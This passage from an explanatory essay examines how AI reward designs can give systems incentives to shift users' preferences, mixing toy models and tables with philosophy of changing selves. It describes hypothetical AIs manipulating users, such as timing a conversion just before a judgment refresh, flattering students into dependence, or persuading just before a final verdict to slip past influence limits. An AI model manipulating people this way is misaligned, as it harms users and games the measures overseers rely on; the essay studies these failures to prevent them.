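Whether an AI has a reason to bring this about depends on how it plans. Suppose that the developer asks Bob for his judgment at the start and again every $n$ steps, and uses his latest answer in between. Bob begins unconverted. Consider an AI that plans across the refreshes, scoring each future step by the judgment that will be in force at that step. It does best to leave Bob alone until the last step before the first refresh and expose him then. That exposure costs 100, but the refresh now records a converted Bob. Every later exposure earns 100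 and keeps him converted for the next refresh. Over $H$ steps, the plan earns

$$-100 + 100(H-n) = 100(H-n-1)$$

The alternative is to score the whole forecast by the current snapshot, as in current-reward-function optimization, even for steps after the next refresh. The table compares the two methods over 12 steps.

| Refresh every | Best influence plan, planning across refreshes | Same plan, scored by the first snapshot | Doing nothing |
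|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | +1,000 | −1,200 | 0 |
| 3 steps | +800 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 6 steps | +500 | −700 | 0 |
| 12 steps | −100 | −100 | 0 |

Refreshing the stored judgment at every step gives the same total as real-time reward. In general, the AI gains from influence once it plans at least two steps past a refresh. An AI that scores by the current snapshot does not influence Bob on any of these schedules.

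In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues work out what such an AI does when it takes a new snapshot at every step. Derek, the reluctant poet, does somewhat better than under initial reward. The AI still pushes him into poetry, but it stops encouraging him once he has come to dislike a poet's life.

Frequent refreshes also give a converted Bob more chances to have a recovery recorded. Suppose he recovers by chance with probability $p$ at each step, and the snapshot is refreshed every $n$ steps. Unless he recovers just before a refresh, the snapshot-scoring AI converts him again before his view is recorded. Each refresh therefore has probability $p$ of recording his recovery, so this takes an average of $n/p$ steps. If $p$ is 5%, that is 20 steps with a refresh at every step and 200 with a refresh every ten.

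How often to ask people for new judgments depends on how the AI plans, so a developer should settle the planning rule first. With snapshot scoring, asking often shortens lock-in to outdated judgments. If the AI plans across refreshes, asking often just means that people it has influenced will judge it sooner.

Training in separate rounds, each against one fixed reward model, is close to snapshot scoring, because no action gets credit from the labels of a later round. But developers can restore that credit without noticing if they run several versions of a chatbot through a few refreshes and keep whichever ends up with the highest ratings, because this selects for versions that shifted their raters' judgments in their own favor.

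Snapshot scoring also doesn't stop a refresh from recording the effects of accidental influence, or of influence that raises the AI's score by changing what people do. If the fitness assistant has made the user crave exercise, the user reports the craving as a preference at the next refresh, and the assistant then has recorded approval for feeding it.

### How the question changes the answer

Refreshing a judgment assumes that asking again measures the same thing as before. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) shows how easily that assumption may fail. In three experiments, people learned the points system of a simple driving game and then compared pairs of short paths. The game deducted 1 point for each move and awarded 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

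People can reasonably compare such paths by adding up the points earned along each, or by judging how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available. A path that collects a nearby coin may earn more points than one that heads for the goal but stops short of it, even though heading for the goal is the better decision. The researchers tried to get people to use one standard or the other without changing what those people valued.

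| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Shift toward points earned | Shift toward good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score on the chosen standard | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to apply the standard | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be sure of |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made answers depend more on points earned. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect, but with groups of nine, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

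Two follow-up experiments gave less predictable results. In one, people who had learned to judge a game by points earned applied that standard to a different game, but people who had learned to judge by the quality of decisions did not, perhaps because that standard takes more effort and they were tired. In the other, which used a version of the game with random tunnels, researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path left the vehicle. The question instead significantly shifted people toward judging the quality of the decisions.

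Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a tool, since reward learning works better when people answer the way the algorithm assumes. In most of their conditions, the altered answers did lead to better reward functions. But the same effect is a problem when refreshing stored judgments, because people's answers differed with the screen, the training or the wording even though everyone had learned the same points system. If a developer redesigns the rating page between two refreshes, users may appear to have changed their minds when only the page has changed.

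People may also answer differently when told what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train an AI changed them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach the system a norm. Someone who knows that a refresh will govern an AI's behavior for the next year may answer with a rule for how the AI ought to treat people in general.

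### Finding a judge the AI hasn't reached

As AI use spreads, developers will find fewer people whom no AI has influenced. Developers don't need such people to remove an AI's incentive to influence people, because the judgments only have to come before that AI's influence. Someone whose tastes were shaped by an older chatbot can still judge a new chatbot's behavior in advance.

Prior exposure to AI weakens the claim that a stored judgment is independent of AI. If people learned to expect flattery from older chatbots, a new one will learn to flatter them even without an incentive to influence anybody. The driving-game experiments don't show how large this effect might be, because they didn't compare people by their previous use of AI. Developers could try to limit the effect in several ways, but each leaves a different part of the problem unsolved.

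One option is to keep a held-out group of randomly chosen people who don't get the product. Suppose 40% of people approve of a certain kind of reply at the start, and a year later 55% of users and 50% of the held-out group approve. The shared 10-point rise probably comes from events or fashion, and the extra 5 points among users probably come from the product. Refreshing the judgments by surveying only users would show a 15-point rise but not how much of it came from the product.

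A held-out group can't show whether the extra 5 points come from manipulation or from something users were right to learn. Its members may also use a competitor's chatbot or spend time with people who use this one, which would make the product's influence look smaller than it is. The comparison also describes an average, so it is weak evidence of what a particular user would have thought without the product.

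With delayed ratings, the same user remains the judge but takes a break from the product before rating its behavior. This suits influence that fades, such as a good mood. If an effect halves every week, a four-week break leaves a sixteenth of it. A break would also work for Bob, who recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but it does nothing about a permanent conversion or a false belief that nobody corrects. The user has to avoid other chatbots during the break, since they could keep the effect going. The users most attached to a product are the least likely to agree to stop, so the people who complete the break may be those the product influenced least.

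Records made before use give the strongest protection because the product can't alter them later. But they age in every way described above, and a person can make a first record for a given product only once. A general statement, such as a request for truthfulness, stays relevant for longer but leaves the developer a lot to interpret. Ratings of sample conversations are more specific, but the samples can sway the rater, as may have happened with the PRISM ratings.

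A pre-use record may therefore be more useful for detecting change than as a permanent standard. At each refresh, the developer can ask the same questions in the same words and see which answers have changed. If a held-out group's answers have changed about as much, the product probably wasn't the main cause.

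## Should the earlier self judge the later one?

When a user's answers change after they start using a product, the developer has to decide which answers the AI should follow. Scoring the AI by the user's initial preferences favors the earlier self, however much the person has changed. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether earlier preferences should take priority, mostly using examples about inheritances, marriages and children.

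### A promise to a younger man

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a case that philosophers now call the Russian nobleman. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age, he does ask for her consent.

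Parfit distinguishes this case from more familiar ways of binding oneself. If a smoker makes a friend promise to withhold cigarettes, the friend can ignore later begging because addiction clouds judgment. But the Russian is thinking clearly when he changes his mind, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. On that view, his wife is still bound only if the man who now wants to release her is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

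Parfit thinks there is such a sense. On the view he explores, a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memories, intentions and character traits. When these weaken enough, it may be more accurate to speak of successive selves, much as historians speak of medieval and modern England. Parfit claims only that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible.

An AI that keeps serving a user's initial preferences is in the wife's position, except that it usually hasn't promised to do so. The Russian foresaw the change, asked someone to resist it, and regarded his ideals as essential to who he was. Someone who clicks on a post does none of these things. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, is closer to the Russian. By Parfit's reasoning, the assistant could keep refusing while a craving clouds her judgment. But a new attitude to fast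 food hardly makes her a different person, so she could release the assistant from her instruction once she is thinking clearly.

The idea of successive selves also weakens the earlier self's authority over the later one. Parfit asks whether a later self must keep promises made by an earlier one with whom it has little in common, and suggests that it may not be bound by them. If the middle-aged Russian is a different self, the young man was giving away someone else's inheritance. A greater difference between them gives the wife more reason to stay loyal to the young man, but it also gives him less right to decide for the older one.

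### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise. A person making a decision acts for all their past, present and future selves, rather as the head of an organization acts for its members. If $U_i(o)$ is the value that self $i$ gives to outcome $o$, the person should use the weighted average

$$U(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(o), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

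The probabilities of the outcomes come only from the person's current beliefs. All the selves want true beliefs, so none can object if the person uses the best-informed ones available. They can object if the person ignores their values, because the selves don't share a common standard for values as they do for beliefs.

Some philosophers would give past selves no weight. Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew answers with the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and then, two weeks ago, lost interest and turned to physics. She owes her university place partly to her earlier selves, who gave up time with friends to practice and study. Pettigrew argues that she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, as she might with a grandmother who had made sacrifices for her. This argument supports giving earlier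 selves some weight, but judging an AI by people's views from before it influenced them would require giving those selves much more.

Two cases from Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, show how much less. In the first, someone rates a child-free life at 12 and life as an adoptive parent at 8. If they adopt, they will come to rate parenthood at 128 and the child-free life at 4. If they don't, their ratings will stay as they are. Let $w$ be the weight of the earlier self and $1-w$ that of the later one. Adopting then scores

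$$8w + 128(1-w) = 128 - 120w$$

while staying child-free scores 12 at any weight. Pettigrew sets $w$ at three quarters, which favors adopting by 38 to 12. A frozen judge is the case where $w = 1$, so adopting scores only 8 and the person should stay child-free. The verdict flips at $w = 116/120$, or about 0.97.

In the second case, the person starts out rating parenthood at 128 and the child-free life at 120. Adopting would make them unhappy in general, and they would then rate parenthood at 12 and the child-free life at 8. Adopting scores $12 + 116w$ and staying child-free scores 120, so adopting scores higher only when $w$ is above about 0.93.

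| Weight of the earlier self | Happy parent: adopt | Happy parent: stay child-free | Unhappy parent: adopt | Unhappy parent: stay child-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen judge) | 8 | 12 | 128 | 120 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 12 | 122.2 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 12 | 99 | 120 |
| 0 | 128 | 12 | 12 | 120 |

The frozen judge rejects a life the person would have loved and recommends one they would rate at 12. Any weight below 0.93 on the earlier self's judgment reverses both verdicts, so even someone who strongly favors the earlier self would usually disagree with a frozen judge here.

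However, the parent's rating of 128 does most of the work in the first case. Suppose that an AI is doing the persuading and can influence how enthusiastic the parent becomes. If the parent ends up rating parenthood at $L$, the verdict flips at

$$w = \frac{L-12}{L-8}$$

This is 0.67 when $L$ is 20, but 0.996 when $L$ is 1,008. If ratings have no upper limit, enough enthusiasm will outweigh the earlier self's judgment at any weight below 1, so only giving that judgment full weight removes the AI's gain from creating the enthusiasm.

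A designer could cap the ratings instead. The zero–one rule, one of the methods Pettigrew discusses for comparing selves, sets each self's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Adopting then scores $1-w$, and staying child-free scores 1 because both selves in the child-free life prefer it. The person should therefore stay child-free if the earlier self has any weight. The choice of scale can thus matter more than the choice of weights, which is the difficulty Carroll and colleagues raised about adding up the two Bobs' ratings.

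### Judging a life by the person who leads it

*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) considers someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. Bykvist argues that they should compare how they would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how they would feel about the life they didn't lead.

This can overrule a preference that both selves share. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) gives an example in which positive numbers mean the person favors a life and negative numbers mean they dislike it.

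| | Rating of life A | Rating of life B |
|---|---|---|
| The person who leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| The person who leads life B | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a person would prefer life A to life B whichever one they led. They would be indifferent to A while leading it (0) but would favor B while leading it (6). Bykvist compares these two attitudes and concludes that B is better for them. In Pettigrew's two cases, the same rule favors adopting for the happy parent and staying child-free for the unhappy one.

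This result is a problem for frozen judges, but it doesn't settle what an AI may do. Bykvist assumes that people's attitudes stay constant throughout each possible life, and he sets aside conflicts between earlier and later selves. The theory also allows for counting only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic. Without that restriction, the theory implies that Bob would be better off as an enthusiastic conspiracy theorist than as someone indifferent to his feed. Applying the restriction requires someone to decide whether Bob's enthusiasm is his own.

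Bykvist also draws on a distinction of Parfit's that limits which earlier preferences could have lasting authority. Some preferences are conditional on the person still having them. Many people, for example, want to be married only for as long as they go on wanting it. Other preferences are unconditional. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest even in a future where they have stopped caring about it. The Russian's socialism was unconditional in this way, but most tastes in videos are not. A frozen judge treats both kinds alike, so it enforces a taste even after the person has lost it.

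### Values that a person can't yet assess

Recorded initial preferences can also be guesses. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and change what they value. Becoming a parent is a standard example. If nobody can know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, they can't give it the value they need to apply the usual theory of rational choice. The happy parent's initial 8 would then be a guess about an unfamiliar life. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

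Pettigrew replies that people can treat their future values as one more uncertainty. They can ask other parents, estimate how likely each reaction is, and take an average. Paul objects that someone who decides by other people's reactions isn't choosing from their own point of view. Pettigrew's method is more practical for a developer, but it replaces the person's own judgment with a forecast. Paul's argument is also weak when the earlier self knows the option well. For example, Bob can understand why he might object to becoming a conspiracy theorist even if he has never been one.

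Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to acquire a value. A student who finds symphonies boring may take a music class in the hope of learning to love them. The student can't yet fully see what is good about the music, but sees enough to make the effort seem worthwhile. Callard calls the student's reasons for taking the class "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the student doesn't yet fully have. On this account, the change can be rational even though the earlier values don't fully justify it and the later ones don't exist yet.

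Suppose a student wants an AI tutor to help them appreciate music they don't yet enjoy. A tutor scored by what the student enjoyed at the start would play something catchier instead. A developer could do better by also recording what the student hopes to appreciate. But the student can't yet say what success would be like, so the tutor would have to fill in the details. It could teach the student to hear more in the music, or merely to feel proud of liking it, and the student's initial wish might be too vague to distinguish between those outcomes.

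### Sour grapes

The earlier self may also have adjusted its preferences to a bad situation. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He worries that people may likewise, without noticing, stop wanting what they can't have, so that satisfying their remaining wants is little evidence of how well off they are. He distinguishes this from deliberately shaping one's own character and from learning. Someone who has tried two ways of life and learned which is better should keep that preference when more options open up, whereas the fox may want the grapes again once it can reach them.

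A judgment recorded before an AI could influence it may still reflect other pressures. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care, risk and obedience. An assistant that served only a user's initial preferences might help them get better at obeying without ever mentioning that they could refuse.

Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many preferences people form in response to limited options are rational and worth pursuing. An injured runner who comes to love coaching has adapted to circumstances, but it would be odd to call that love a mistake. Bruckner separates good adaptations from bad ones by how the person appraises the preference. This test respects people who have made good lives within limits that outsiders pity. It works less well when the pressure that shaped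 the preference also shaped the standards they use to appraise it.

### Why approval afterward isn't enough

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, asks what makes a change of values legitimate, regardless of what the values are. Suppose two people take up meditation and come to value it above everything else. One tried a few classes and kept going. The other joined a group that deprived its members of sleep and cut them off from their friends. The second change seems wrong in a way the first doesn't, even though both led to the same value. Ammann's provisional answer is that legitimacy depends on how far people directed the process themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

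*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Evaluating an AI by people's earlier judgments helps mainly with avoiding illegitimate changes. It can also make the AI more likely to prevent legitimate ones, as it did for the therapy client whose stored judgment favored unhealthy patterns of thought.

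Asking people afterward whether they approve may be simpler than examining the process, but their approval may itself be a result of the influence. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it steered would approve of it afterward, on full and clear-headed reflection. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and Sunstein saw that a nudge can pass this test by changing what people value. If a government nudged the happy parent into adopting, the parent would be glad afterward, although the nudge went against everything they wanted at the time.

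Requiring approval both before and after isn't enough either. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, by 128 to 120 and then by 12 to 8, and still ends up with a life they rate far lower than the one they gave up. Pettigrew's own test requires the weighted averages to favor the nudge both before and after it. This correctly rules out the nudge for the unhappy parent, but with the weights Pettigrew chooses, it allows the nudge for the happy parent, mostly because of an enthusiasm that the nudge itself would create. A company with a very persuasive AI could defend a conversion in the same way.

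Approval afterward isn't clearly necessary either. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, who has a novel in mind that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, the book would fall short of them, and she would wish she had never started. Yet she would have chosen the project freely and learned from her own work, so it's hard to call the change in her standards illegitimate. She might be glad of the new standards and regret only the book. If an AI helped her write it, her later self would disapprove of that help even though the AI hadn't manipulated her.

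### Independence and knowledge

The best argument for relying on the earlier self's judgment is that the AI hadn't yet influenced it. The earlier self may be ignorant, prejudiced or resigned to bad circumstances, but the AI didn't create those faults to gain approval. This gives developers a reason to prefer the earlier self's judgment when they can't tell whether the later self approves because it learned something or because the AI manipulated it, as with Alice's fast food.

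This argument applies only to changes that the AI caused. If Bob changes his mind because of a library book, his later judgment is as independent of the AI as his earlier one, and it also draws on what he read. Parfit's Russian had a separate reason for binding his later self, because he regarded his ideals as essential to him. Unless Bob has a similar commitment, the independence argument gives an AI no reason to hold him to his old view.

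The best argument against using the earlier self's judgment is that the earlier self may know less. Suppose a patient refuses physiotherapy because they expect the pain to last, and an AI correctly explains that it usually fades within weeks. If the AI were scored by the earlier refusal, it would get no credit for the explanation. A developer could give the patient the facts before recording their judgment, preferably from a source other than the AI. This can correct mistakes caused by missing information, but if Paul is right, some things can't be learned in advance.

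The conflict is sharpest when the AI is the teacher, because taking the course informs the student but also ends their independence from the AI. The Russian's arrangement with his wife suggests a more modest role for the earlier self. Before using a product, people could say which changes of mind they would accept from an AI and which methods it may use, such as giving evidence but not exploiting loneliness. They can do this without knowing what they will come to value, though they can't anticipate every method an AI might find.

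## Which designs let people learn from an AI without rewarding manipulation?

A student who finds statistics dull uses an AI tutor to get through an exam, and later starts reading about statistics for pleasure. The tutor's clear explanations could have caused this change. The tutor could also have praised every answer until the student craved the praise and mistook that craving for interest in statistics.

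An AI tutor could lead a student to like statistics through good teaching or through flattery. A training objective can forbid this change in the student, give the tutor no credit for it, or reward it. Forbidding the change rules out the good teaching as well as the flattery. If the tutor gets no credit, the student may still come to like statistics, but only as a side effect. Rewarding the change rewards both methods, and may reward flattery more.

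### Eight objectives on the same cases

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives on small, hand-built examples, including Bob with his conspiracy posts and Derek, the reluctant poet. The table assumes that Bob starts unconverted and that the AI plans at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Who grades each step | Treatment of a change in the person | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
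|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Rewards it if the changed person gives higher scores | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards it if the final person approves | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No credit for the change itself | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | No credit for the change itself | No | Yes |
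| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step | Forbids it | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, one step at a time | No credit for later gains | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | No credit for the change itself | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Allows it if no self is worse off than without the AI | No | No |

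Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD both make doing nothing the AI's best policy in both men's cases. The only other objective that does so is a privileged-self objective, and only if the designer happens to pick the right self.

Real-time reward can also favor a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone's original self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. But over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing earns 15. The AI changes the person only because the changed person rates both options higher.

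### Forbidding all influence, or trusting one self

Constrained real-time reward deals with this by allowing only policies under which the person develops exactly as they would have without the AI:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Once the AI can't affect which self does the grading, it can safely serve whoever the person is at each step. The price shows up in the tutoring case. Suppose the tutor has four possible plans for the course, and three versions of the student could grade them, with these invented totals:

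| Plan | Who the student becomes | Bored student's total | Interested student's total | Praise-dependent student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Bored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drill exam tricks | Bored | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Teach the subject | Interested | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Praise every answer | Praise-dependent | −3 | −5 | 20 |

Constrained real-time reward rules out both teaching and praise, so the tutor drills exam tricks. Initial reward and natural shifts allow teaching, but the tutor still drills because the bored student prefers it. Under final reward, the tutor gives praise.

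The constraint also forbids an AI from preventing a change in preferences that would have happened without it. If a student who already liked statistics would have lost interest on their own, a tutor that kept them interested would violate the constraint. And since $\theta$ includes beliefs, correcting a mistake can also violate it if the correction changes how the student rates things.

Privileged reward scores every step by the judgment of one chosen self, $\theta^*$. If the designer thinks the interested student is the right judge and chooses that self as $\theta^*$, the tutor teaches. The chosen self can be an ideal that nobody ever reaches, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

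Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula can tell us which self to trust. Bob's case has the same states, actions and rewards as that of the tired woman whom an AI trainer nudges to exercise, so any formula that uses only those will recommend influencing both people or neither. Yet many readers will think the trainer may nudge her but the recommender may not convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that this result depends partly on what the models leave out, such as whether the AI told the truth, but they doubt that anyone could put everything relevant into the reward numbers.

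### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD avoids choosing among the selves by giving each of them a veto. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns if a single self $\theta$ grades every step:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta)\right]$$

A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if every self in $\Theta$ likes it at least as much as inaction:

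$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\Theta$ contains every self the person has some chance of becoming under some policy. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for at least one self and at least as good for all the rest.

If a policy shows Bob $n$ conspiracy posts on average, his original self gives it $-100n$ and gives inaction 0, so the policy passes only if $n = 0$. The result is the same if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, because he could still recover, and his recovered self has a veto. This avoids the lock-in that initial reward produces.

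In the tutoring table, praise fails because the bored student and the interested student both rate it below zero. Teaching passes with ratings of 2, 10 and 1. Drilling exam tricks also passes, and neither option is better for every self, so ParetoUD permits teaching without preferring it to drilling. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example in which Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can talk Taylor into either career, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck would be worst, so ParetoUD lets the AI pick the career. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a voting rule might share the gains fairly among the selves, but leave this for later work.

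Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes. That is true of the first test, but inaction fails the second whenever some plan helps one self and harms none, as teaching does here. Their worry about caution is still reasonable, because $\Theta$ includes every self the tutor could create, even those it never tries to create. If the tutor could also turn the student into someone who despises education and rates teaching at −1, that self would veto teaching. The more persuasive an AI is, the more selves it could create, and the fewer policies will pass.

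The rule can also be too lax, because it compares whole policies with inaction. Suppose the tutor teaches with probability 0.7 and otherwise praises every answer. The three students' expected totals are 0.5, 5.5 and 6.7, so the policy passes. It is also efficient, since any reduction in praise would make the praise-dependent student worse off. A very useful tutor could therefore manipulate students to some extent and still pass, because the benefits of its teaching would offset the harm. Testing each action separately would prevent this but make the rule even stricter.

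The example of Charlie, whom an AI can frighten into drinking more water, shows another weakness. Carroll and colleagues list raising his target to three units as an optimal policy under ParetoUD. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. His anxiety doesn't count against the policy because, in their model, it depends only on which version of Charlie is evaluating, so it is the same for every outcome that version compares. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to judge. Charlie might well have objected to being frightened, but the model doesn't include his opinions about the methods used to influence him.

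### Asking about the method beforehand

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference that a person could state before using an AI. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to lose a prejudice. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. For example, someone may welcome a new taste that comes from study but reject the same taste if it comes from subliminal messages.

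*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that recommenders need to know which preferences users want to have. A guilty pleasure, for example, is something a person likes but wishes they didn't. People can also want to acquire a taste, as with the researcher on the paper who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender does harm if it works against such a wish or traps the person in a taste they want to leave. Ashton and Franklin therefore criticize both Carroll and colleagues' (2022) penalty on preference shifts and path-specific objectives, because neither distinguishes shifts the user welcomes from those they don't. The criticism fits the penalty better, because a path-specific objective doesn't stop a welcome change, though it gives the AI no reason to help with one.

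The statistics student could state both kinds of preference before the course. They might want to learn to enjoy the subject through explanations and hard problems, and might refuse praise they haven't earned. A developer could then exclude any plan that uses a refused method and reward progress toward the change the student asked for. Unlike ParetoUD, this would give the tutor a reason to prefer teaching to drilling. It would also rule out flattery, even if the flattered student later approved of it.

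Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and then act on the new ones. Scoring the AI by a record made before use removes the incentive to do this, but the record becomes outdated over time. They expect meta-preferences to change more slowly than ordinary preferences, though a serious illness, for example, can change them. An AI may also manipulate people with a permitted method, for instance by choosing only the true examples that favor one side. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a recommender shouldn't fill someone's evenings with opera because of a passing wish to like it.

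The system also has to ask people what they wish, rather than infer it from their behavior. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires, the desires they endorse on reflection, because behavior reveals so little about them. Brown quotes a simplified ranking formula that weights a likely comment three times as much as a likely like, and a likely share ten times as much. The formula deducts points for clickbait but has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who shares such posts. Studies of real feeds support the concern. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group, compared with a chronological feed. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed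 algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 US users and described engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people state.

Asking someone a question can create an answer as well as reveal one they already had. Brown imagines a lawyer who doesn't realize she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. So the AI being evaluated shouldn't ask the questions.

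The best evidence that it helps to ask people what they would ideally prefer comes from Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, they fitted recommendations either to what people actually preferred or to what they would ideally prefer. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and thought their time was better spent. This shows that a system can usefully serve people's ideals, but not whether the recommendations changed anyone's tastes, or changed them in ways people had agreed to.

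People can also say in advance how they feel about influence in general. In the PRISM participants' written descriptions, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18% opposed an AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others feared that companies, governments or designers would build in a bias. But participants sometimes added conditions, such as accepting a behavior only if the user asks for it, and a single yes or no to influence would not record them.

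Ashton and Franklin also propose asking for consent just before a recommendation that might change the user, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that a warning alone may be weak protection. In that study, a chatbot discussed a personal issue with each user over eight turns and treated the user's conduct as justified throughout. Labels changed how users saw the chatbot without changing its influence on them. A warning may therefore do little for people who keep using a system, though it can help those who decide to stop.

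### Limits on influence and a verdict at the end

Constructive Alignment, the proposal by Kanwal and Tran, makes rules about influence part of the objective. The AI pursues an estimate $\hat R$ of the person's well-being over the whole course of events $\tau$, within limits:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon, \quad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \quad \Delta(t) \le \delta$$

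$D$ measures how much the person regrets what happened, judged by their final preferences, $\theta_T$. $\Delta(t)$ is the distance at time $t$ between the person's expected preferences with the AI and those under a baseline policy. Kanwal and Tran call $B$ an influence budget and describe $\delta$ as a limit on speed.

The regret rule can give the AI a new reason to persuade people. Suppose regret runs from 0 to 1, the rule allows at most 0.3, and shifting a person's preferences toward a plan reduces their regret by the same amount. If the AI estimates that a plan is good for someone whose regret would be 0.8, it can't use the plan unless it first shifts their preferences by at least 0.5. The table adds a limit of $\delta = 0.2$ and assumes that the budget $B$ is large enough not to matter.

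| Regret if the person doesn't change | Shift that the plan needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | Allowed |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | Allowed after persuasion |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Blocked |

The limits contain the problem when the necessary shift is large, but not for borderline plans, where a little persuasion is enough. Lowering $\delta$ would block more of these plans, but it would also restrict teaching, because $\delta$ limits how far preferences move regardless of the cause. A tutor whose student's preferences move by 0.6 needs $\delta$ to be at least 0.6, and the third plan would then pass as well.

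Kanwal and Tran suggest a different baseline for education, such as what a human tutor would have done. If a human tutor would have moved the student by 0.5 and the AI moves them by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 counts against the AI. This is sensible where good human practice exists, but it lets whoever picks the baseline decide which changes count as normal.

The formulas have gaps that a developer would need to fix:

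- **Speed.** $\Delta(t)$ is the gap from the baseline at time $t$, so $\delta$ caps the size of the gap and not how fast it grows. The AI could use up the whole allowance in one step. Limiting the change in the gap from one step to the next would be closer to a speed limit.
- **Timing.** The budget adds up the gap at every step. A shift of 0.1 that lasts 50 weeks uses 5 units, while the same shift in the last week uses 0.1. Persuasion is therefore cheapest just before the final self gives its verdict.
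- **Averages.** The distance compares expected preferences. An AI that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could leave the average where it was and register no influence. Constrained real-time reward compares whole distributions and would catch this.

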